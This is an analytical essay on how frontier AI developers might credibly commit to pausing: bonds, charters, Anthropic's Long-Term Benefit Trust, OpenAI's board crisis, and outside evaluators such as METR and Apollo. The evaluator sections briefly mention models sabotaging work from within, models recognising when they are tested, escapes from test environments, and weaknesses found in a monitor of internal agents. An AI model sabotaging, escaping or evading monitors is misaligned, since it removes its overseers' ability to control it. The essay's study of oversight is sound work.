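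But how far a delay sets a developer back depends on what its rivals are doing. RogerDearnaley also notes that OpenAI had already slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. Its two general pauses lasted up to 25 days in total, and it held some work back for longer. If both companies lose about a month, neither gains much on the other. That is good for everyone else because the whole race slows slightly, but it makes each company's restraint weaker evidence of what it would do if a pause meant losing its place. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay, so investors do not seem to have expected it to lose its place.

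The pauses were also limited in ways that suited the developers. Existing products stayed on sale, and most of the pauses let research continue in some form. Only OpenAI's September halt covered nearly all the important work on its best models, and it lasted less than two weeks. None gave a rival time to take a clear lead, though it is too early to judge Anthropic's delay. Its effect will not show until the date when the next model would have been ready.

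The two interpretations are compatible. The companies seem to have been sincere about security and containment and willing to spend a lot of money on both. That doesn't show that either would give up a lead it considered dangerous in itself, since neither has yet claimed to have one. It is also easier to stop because of a faulty filter, which engineers can fix before going back to work. A company that stopped because it was too far ahead could resume only when its rivals had caught up or someone else had made the lead safe.

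A developer's pause may also be hardest to trust when the stakes are highest. A fourth commenter, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because Anthropic would ruin its reputation for a very small gain. But Afterimage makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when a small gain could decide the race.

Anthropic's decision in January will be better evidence than its announcement in November. The company has said it could extend the delay if its security and alignment still fall short of the new standard. An extension would be a much clearer sacrifice if OpenAI or Google had overtaken Anthropic by then.

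## How a developer can bind itself in advance

All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were voluntary, and the companies could have ended them at any time. A company that wants others to rely on its restraint has to give up some of that freedom in advance. Theorists call this a precommitment, a step that either penalizes the company for breaking its promise or makes breaking it impossible.

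### What makes a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his hostage, but fears that the hostage will go to the police. The hostage gladly promises silence, but he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the hostage to confess to a crime of his own, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely let him go, because he can expose the hostage's crime if the hostage talks.

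In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own later wishes. In his view, binding requires a person to change something in the outside world, so a firm resolution doesn't count. The person must also make the change while doing so is easier than resisting the temptation will be later. Odysseus, for example, had his crew block their ears and told them to tighten his ropes if he asked for release.

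These accounts suggest three questions to ask about any promise:

- Can others see whether the promiser is keeping it?
- Would breaking it cost the promiser more than it gained?
- Does the promiser need someone else's consent to cancel it?

A frontier developer has to convince others, as someone who gives a hostage does, and guard against its own future judgement, as Odysseus did. Outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere, and even a sincere developer may misjudge a lead it wants to keep.

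Elster cautioned in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that an organisation is not a single person, and that people who claim to be binding themselves are often binding others, such as their successors.

### Promises that the company can rewrite

In most safety framework promises, a company commits to taking a certain precaution if a model reaches a threshold. Outsiders can read the promise but see little of the evidence on whether the model has reached the threshold. A company that breaks its promise loses some of its reputation, and it can avoid even that by changing the text first. Anthropic's policy only requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Requiring three months' notice would give critics and staff time to object, and would prevent a company from loosening a rule a week before the rule applied.

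Companies have also kept their strictest promises out of legally enforceable documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI, points out that violating the framework can bring penalties in California, and that the framework omits the promise to halt development at the Critical level. That promise remains only in OpenAI's voluntary policy. The campaign thinks the omission casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment. A kinder explanation is that no lawyer would advise a company to risk legal penalties over promises the law doesn't require. Either way, OpenAI would risk little more than its reputation by breaking the promise.

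Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors, such as its promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead. These commitments avoid the problem of one developer pausing while others continue. But to prove that Anthropic had broken such a commitment, an outsider would need to know how far ahead the company was and what it believed about its rivals. Even Anthropic will often have to guess whether a commitment applies.

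Another of these commitments is easier to check. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better precaution, and could match it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. If the competitor publishes its precaution, outsiders can see whether Anthropic matches it. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Two companies that make such promises can also end up waiting for each other. If each has agreed to be careful once the other demonstrably is, and both keep their methods secret, neither promise takes effect.

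### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety.

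OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met. It could conclude that they aren't if it judges that a rival's values or precautions fall short or that AGI is still more than two years away, or if it expects to get there first. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that believes this has no obligation to its rivals under the clause, even if one of them is ahead on public tests.

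The clause's status is uncertain. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that didn't mention stepping aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company no longer intended to do so. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the clause intact. OpenAI has also agreed to publish the charter as part of a legal settlement with California's attorney general over the company's structure. That makes the clause harder to remove but doesn't ensure that OpenAI will follow it, and OpenAI has given little sign of how it regards the clause.

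Keeping the promise could even create a destabilizing lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race with fewer teams and less enmity is safer. But if OpenAI stopped competing and lent Anthropic its staff and computers, Anthropic would suddenly be much further ahead of everyone else. OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent a careless race, and the clause offers no protection against a careful winner with too much power. An agreement between two of the largest competitors to stop competing might also break antitrust law.

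### OpenAI's profit cap

A company can also limit what it stands to gain from winning. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, however far OpenAI pulled ahead, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The cap weakened the financial motive for extending an already enormous lead.

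OpenAI's profit cap was less strict than it appeared. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap. He said the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

This is an odd reason to remove the cap, since few investors would ever have reached it unless one company dominated. But the cap did make it harder for OpenAI to raise money than for competitors without one, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment in OpenAI conditional on a new structure.

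OpenAI's cap on investors' profits failed as a precommitment because the investors, who might have objected to a change, stood to gain from it. Only the nonprofit stood to lose, and in exchange it received about a quarter of the new company, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit now does better than it would have under the old rules. But those rules gave it nearly all the profit above the cap, so it would do much worse now if OpenAI is extremely successful.

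### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board had full legal authority over OpenAI and tried to use it in 2023. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors and employees had no vote.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and employees still had ways to resist. Within three days Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who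 had removed him lost their seats.

The directors had formal authority, but OpenAI's value lay in people who could leave and continue the work elsewhere. A board that ordered a long pause because the company was too far ahead could meet the same resistance. Its employees would lose money, and a rival would gladly hire them.

The crisis is imperfect evidence about such a pause. The directors explained very little in public, so employees had no strong argument to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was not over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff might accept a pause if the board showed them good evidence of danger. But Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, later wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

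### The attorneys general and the restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

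After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with Microsoft holding 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The conditions are in the Delaware statement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain checked each condition in September 2026.

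| Condition | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | In force, but all of the nonprofit's directors except one also sit on the company's board |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and no financial interest | In the company's charter, but OpenAI has not published what counts as safety and security |
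| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds permit it | The committee's chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The company supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Nobody named, with the deadline in late October |
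| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | First report not yet published |

These conditions are harder to cancel than anything in a safety framework. The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes. Not For Private Gain noted when the deal was new that both attorneys general had said they were prepared to enforce their terms.

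The rule on safety decisions also addresses the conflict of interest directly, by requiring directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests. But a director who believes the world is safer with OpenAI in front could consider only the mission and still refuse to slow down. It is also unclear whether the size of OpenAI's lead counts as a "safety and security" issue. If the company treats it as commercial strategy, the rule doesn't apply.

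A critic of the deal named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business (*The Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2025). The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" without meeting resistance, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Nobody outside the company knows which models were delayed or for how long.

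The committee consists of part-time directors, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they knew about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face incident in July. They would also need more than the power to stop a release, because a company can extend its research lead while keeping a model in-house. The memorandum lets them require other measures and oversee development, but halting releases is the strongest step it names.

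OpenAI may still loosen the arrangement. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares that carry its control, and it need only give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the change. OpenAI has not yet confirmed that the nonprofit's powers would remain if the company went public.

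### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave part of the control over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Its status as a public benefit corporation would be a weak constraint by itself, because directors have wide discretion over how to balance profit against the public interest, and members of the public can't sue if directors get that balance wrong. Shareholders can sue, and since the company went public, a holding worth $2 million (about 24,100 shares at the offer price) has been enough to do so under Delaware law.

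Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further by giving its trustees a special class of shares that elects some of the company's directors. The number of directors elected this way grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones, who serve renewable one-year terms.

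*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust now elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval. The IPO left this majority in place but changed who elects the other three. The seven co-founders' joint company now decides those seats because it holds a single new share with 50.1% of the general vote.

This protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient investors but does much less to protect the public from those leaders' mistakes. If the three directors the founders elect side with the chief executive, it takes all four of the Trust's directors to outvote them. The founders' share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

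The Trust's powers can also be changed. Under Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can now overrule it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a separate class of employee shares that vote only on certain limited matters. So Anthropic's management would need employees' help to cancel the arrangement, but those employees also own much of the company. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, so their consent is less of a formality than an ordinary investor's would be.

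In a dispute over a dangerous lead, the trustees would have to act mostly through the directors they appoint, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Lichtenberg lists the four current trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

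Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to get expert help by demanding, in public or in private, an outside review of any Risk Report. The company needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. The Trust can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much, which makes an outside review compulsory if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold. These powers are useful for checking a self-classification, but they are set out in Anthropic's safety policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust, without its consent. The trustees' best protection against such a change is that they elect most of the board.

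### How large a bond would have to be

A developer could also deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it if that body found that the developer had broken a promise. Builders commonly post bonds of this kind to guarantee that they will finish a job. No frontier developer is known to have posted one to guarantee a pause.

Let *B* be what the company gains by breaking the promise, *q* the chance that it forfeits the bond if it does, and *F* the size of the bond. The company has no expected net gain from breaking the promise as long as *qF* is at least *B*, so the bond must be at least *B*/*q*.

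Suppose a company has promised a six-week delay that would cost it $2 billion (*B*), and has posted a bond that it forfeits if a judge finds it broke the promise. If the judge would catch a breach half the time (*q* = 0.5), the bond must be at least $4 billion to remove the financial incentive to break the promise. If there is also a chance *f* that the company loses the bond despite keeping the promise, the bond must be at least *B*/(*q* − *f*). With *f* at 10%, that is $5 billion, and a company that keeps its promise would still lose $0.5 billion on average.

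The table ignores such mistakes and shows the smallest bond that would work.

| Gain from breaking the promise | 90% chance of forfeiting | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| $100 billion | $111 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

Anthropic could easily afford a bond for a six-week delay. It had $131 billion before its flotation, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised. If it deposited all of this, about $248 billion, and had a 50% chance of forfeiting it, the expected loss would outweigh a gain of up to $124 billion from breaking its promise. That gain would be roughly 9% of the company's value at the offer price, based on Lichtenberg's share figures, and the share price rose by more than that on 30 November alone. A bond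 could therefore secure a modest promise, but not one covering the last months of a race whose winner might be worth several times as much.

The company's shareholders would pay the penalty for a decision its executives make, so a bond might work better if the executives pledged their own shares. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. But each has promised to give 80% of that away, so most of what they forfeited would have gone to charity anyway.

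### Sharing the winnings

Another approach is to make breaking the promise less profitable. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which a developer agrees in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They measured profits as a share of world output, so an ordinary successful company would pay nothing.

A developer could, for example, promise to give up half of any yearly profits above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If an extra-large lead raised its profits from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, the developer would keep $600 billion of the increase. Courts could enforce the promise as a contract, and audited accounts would show whether the developer had paid.

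Companies give up little by making this promise while such profits seem remote, and would have strong reason to escape it as the profits came closer. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and OpenAI removed it long before most investors could have reached the limit. Giving away shares at the start is harder to reverse. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, although the fund is Anthropic's own. Sharing money also does not reduce the leader's power, so a government that feared a rival's AI would still fear it if the owner gave half the profits to charity.

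### Waiting periods and mutual promises

Under a fixed waiting period, a developer waits a set number of days before it uses a new model for a certain purpose, so nobody has to decide whether its lead is dangerous. American law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, whether or not they think the merger would do any harm.

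Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research is just as simple, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it without anyone else's agreement. A fixed wait will also be too short for some models and needlessly long for others.

Competitors could also sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. Each company could then sign without fear of having to stop alone. Once the agreement is in force, a company that wants to leave could have to get the other signatories' consent or forfeit a bond.

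An agreement's chance of taking effect depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. Suppose five developers matter and each independently has an 80% chance of signing. An agreement that needs all five has a 33% chance of taking effect, while one that needs any four has a 74% chance but may leave one company free to race ahead. Treaties face the same difficulty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it and has never come into force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of the harmful chemicals, and it took effect within about 16 months.

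When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, several rival chief executives agreed within hours, but they signed nothing of this kind. Signing would require them to define what they were limiting and let somebody check. They might also need the government to assure them that an agreement to slow down wouldn't count as illegal collusion. A company that expects the agreement to fail can also sign it purely for publicity.

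### Protected channels for employees

All these measures work better if insiders can report a breach. In May 2024 news emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements.

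Anthropic's policy now bars non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to more than one person, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a summary every quarter, and complaints about that officer also go to a director. The company also promises to protect anyone who reports a breach against retaliation.

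Employees can see much more than outsiders, and a company can't easily make hundreds of them forget what they know. But Anthropic wrote these rules and can amend them. Employees also can't report a breach unless the company's promise is clear enough for them to tell when it has been broken. An employee who thinks the company's lead has become dangerous, while the chief executive sincerely disagrees, has no violation to report.

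### The case against rigid promises

A company that binds itself before it understands the danger may choose the wrong commitments. Anthropic's first policies required a full round of tests at least every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because it found that the schedule pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also concluded that one of its early triggers for stronger precautions, a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently, had been set too low. It now considers fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid".

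A mistaken promise to halt could do more harm than a mistaken testing schedule. If a careful leading developer has bound itself to stop at a threshold that turns out to be harmless, stopping could give a careless rival the lead without making anyone safer.

How strong this objection is depends on how often a company would misuse the freedom to break its promise. Suppose halting is right in 80% of the situations where a promise to halt applies and harmful in the other 20%. A company that can break the promise avoids all the harmful halts, but will also talk itself out of some necessary ones. If wrongly halting and wrongly continuing are equally bad, a binding promise is better only when the company would otherwise skip more than 25% of the necessary halts. If wrongly continuing is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

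People whose greatest fear is a runaway lead will therefore favour rigid promises, even from a company they mostly trust. Those who think a careless successor would be just as dangerous can reasonably want more flexibility. The experiments on self-serving judgement make a figure of 2.5% easy to believe, but they can't show whether the true figure is above 25%.

A company can also keep the flexibility to drop its promise but give up sole control over that decision. It could promise to halt unless an outside party agrees that the promise no longer makes sense. OpenAI's memorandum with California works like this, since neither side can end it alone. But the outside party must be able to judge whether the promise still makes sense. California's attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, and that power doesn't cover a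 finding that OpenAI's lead is safe.

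## Outside evaluators and auditors as judges

If a company needs an outsider's consent before it can drop a promise, the outsider must know enough to judge its lead. Several organisations already test frontier models, and in 2026 some began working inside the companies. To rule on a lead, such a judge would need:

- access to unreleased models, which developers use for research before the public can try them
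- internal measures of how fast the research is moving
- some knowledge of rivals, because a lead is a difference between companies
- freedom to publish the verdict and the reasons for it
- a consequence that follows from the verdict.

A judge who knew everything about Anthropic but little about OpenAI could still badly misjudge the gap between them, which is easy to overlook. METR thinks Anthropic could be improving its models anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If Anthropic is exactly three months ahead, the gap in ability is worth about four to nine months of progress at the old pace. If a judge instead knows that the speed is exactly twice the old pace, but knows only that the lead is between one and five months, the gap is worth anywhere from two to ten months, a wider range.

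### Anthropic's rules on external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated research threshold and has a "significantly redacted" public version, meaning one that leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far, but the threshold condition depends on the company's own conclusion.

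The rule therefore fails when an outside judge would be most useful. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no review is required that could correct the mistake. The Trust can request a review of any report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviews so far have happened mainly because Anthropic wanted them.

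Anthropic must choose reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and who have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. The policy rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. Anthropic consults its board about the choice and needs the Trust's approval.

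Reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether any redaction affects a point they disagree with the company about. They can't reveal trade secrets such as a model's size or cost, but they may otherwise criticise Anthropic freely, including for how it handled the review.

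Outside reviewers' verdicts have no formal effect. Reviewers get the report up to a week after Anthropic's board and the Trust do, and by then executives have normally approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their review could appear five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may eventually require this. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of work.

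### What the reviews have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that models might sabotage work from within. In the 2026 review, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

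METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes problems with the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had mainly relied on. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the company could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

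Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think the company had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people towards answers that ruled out the danger.

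METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a field. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey.

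The review of the August report revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

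The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But Anthropic's threshold depends on a doubling, and readers of the public version could easily have thought the company was well short of one. At least 200 employees had access to the full report, yet the public learned of the difference between the two versions from an outside reviewer.

Both reviews of automated research came late. METR published the one on Opus 4.6 in May, a month after Anthropic announced the stronger Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The other appeared on 5 November and assessed models from mid-July. At twice the old pace of progress, that delay is equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace. Five days after the November review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, although Anthropic had already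 warned prospective investors that it might be close to the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a developer's staff and systems, similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a model's test scores can't reveal, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

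In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit such a team, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

By then METR was already assessing the speed of research at Anthropic. The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October and involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also learned when unreleased models had become available to most employees, which shows how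 early a model can begin to help with research. Brinsa reports that they did not ask to try those models and that Anthropic did not offer to let them.

Even with this access, the answer was uncertain. METR's main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' ability, or that the models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also considered private evidence, and most of the team concluded that the true figure was probably about two.

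Anthropic also limited what METR could check. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic could redact non-public information without METR's agreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but stood by the company's reasons for them.

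Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication of the employees' risk analysis. This gives METR more freedom than it had when it reviewed the February report, because Anthropic then had the right to block the review entirely. Anthropic did not block it or redact anything.

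Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture has a different kind of interest, because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. This gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though its assessments may still be correct.

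OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and intends to test its monitoring again.
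- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.
- Transluce, the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI's agents in September, is the fourth.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

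Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of partners but doesn't think it has kept Altman's promise of employee-like access, because each assessor sees only what OpenAI has agreed to provide for its task. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz it looks more like a contractor's work than a judge's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Its refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor has an unusual conflict of interest when the company it assesses might buy it.

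Outsiders find weaknesses that insiders miss. One METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. But testing a monitoring system is a different task from judging whether a developer's lead is dangerous. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and the company has announced no outside assessment of how fast its research is going.

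### Is METR independent enough?

METR is a nonprofit and says that donations fund it. Developers have given it access and free use of their models, but it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment of research speed. It has a policy on conflicts of interest and discloses those it can't remove.

Karpf doubts that such a team could stay independent for long. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and its competitors have offered top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If evaluators earn similar salaries, Karpf expects the money to come from people who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf predicts that either people would move back and forth between evaluating Anthropic and working for it, or the evaluators would be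 outmatched.

One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, then received and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover shareholdings and close personal relationships but don't mention job negotiations.

METR can probably afford better salaries than Karpf assumes. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, which would cover about 175 person-years of work at $400,000 each if it all went to salaries. METR still can't match the highest offers. Donors may have their own interests, especially if they own shares in AI companies, so METR's independence depends on who its donors are as well as on its refusal of developers' money.

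Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks it would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

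Anthropic's rules bar close personal ties, but only for the people conducting a review and those above them. The rules don't cover friendship or a shared workplace. In a field this small, a stricter rule might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

Gyges has a strong case on staffing. Six people can't follow everything in a large, fast-moving company, and METR spent only about half a person-year on research speed. The abandoned check of computing power also supports Gyges on authority, because Anthropic could simply end it. METR's only remedy was to tell the public. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

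METR's record is better than these objections suggest. It has told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that a survey result was wrong and that a reassuring phrase hid a close call. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to have said these things. But in both reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. No one has yet seen how a developer responds when METR tells it that its risk is high, including whether it lets the evaluators stay.

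### Self-improvement at OpenAI

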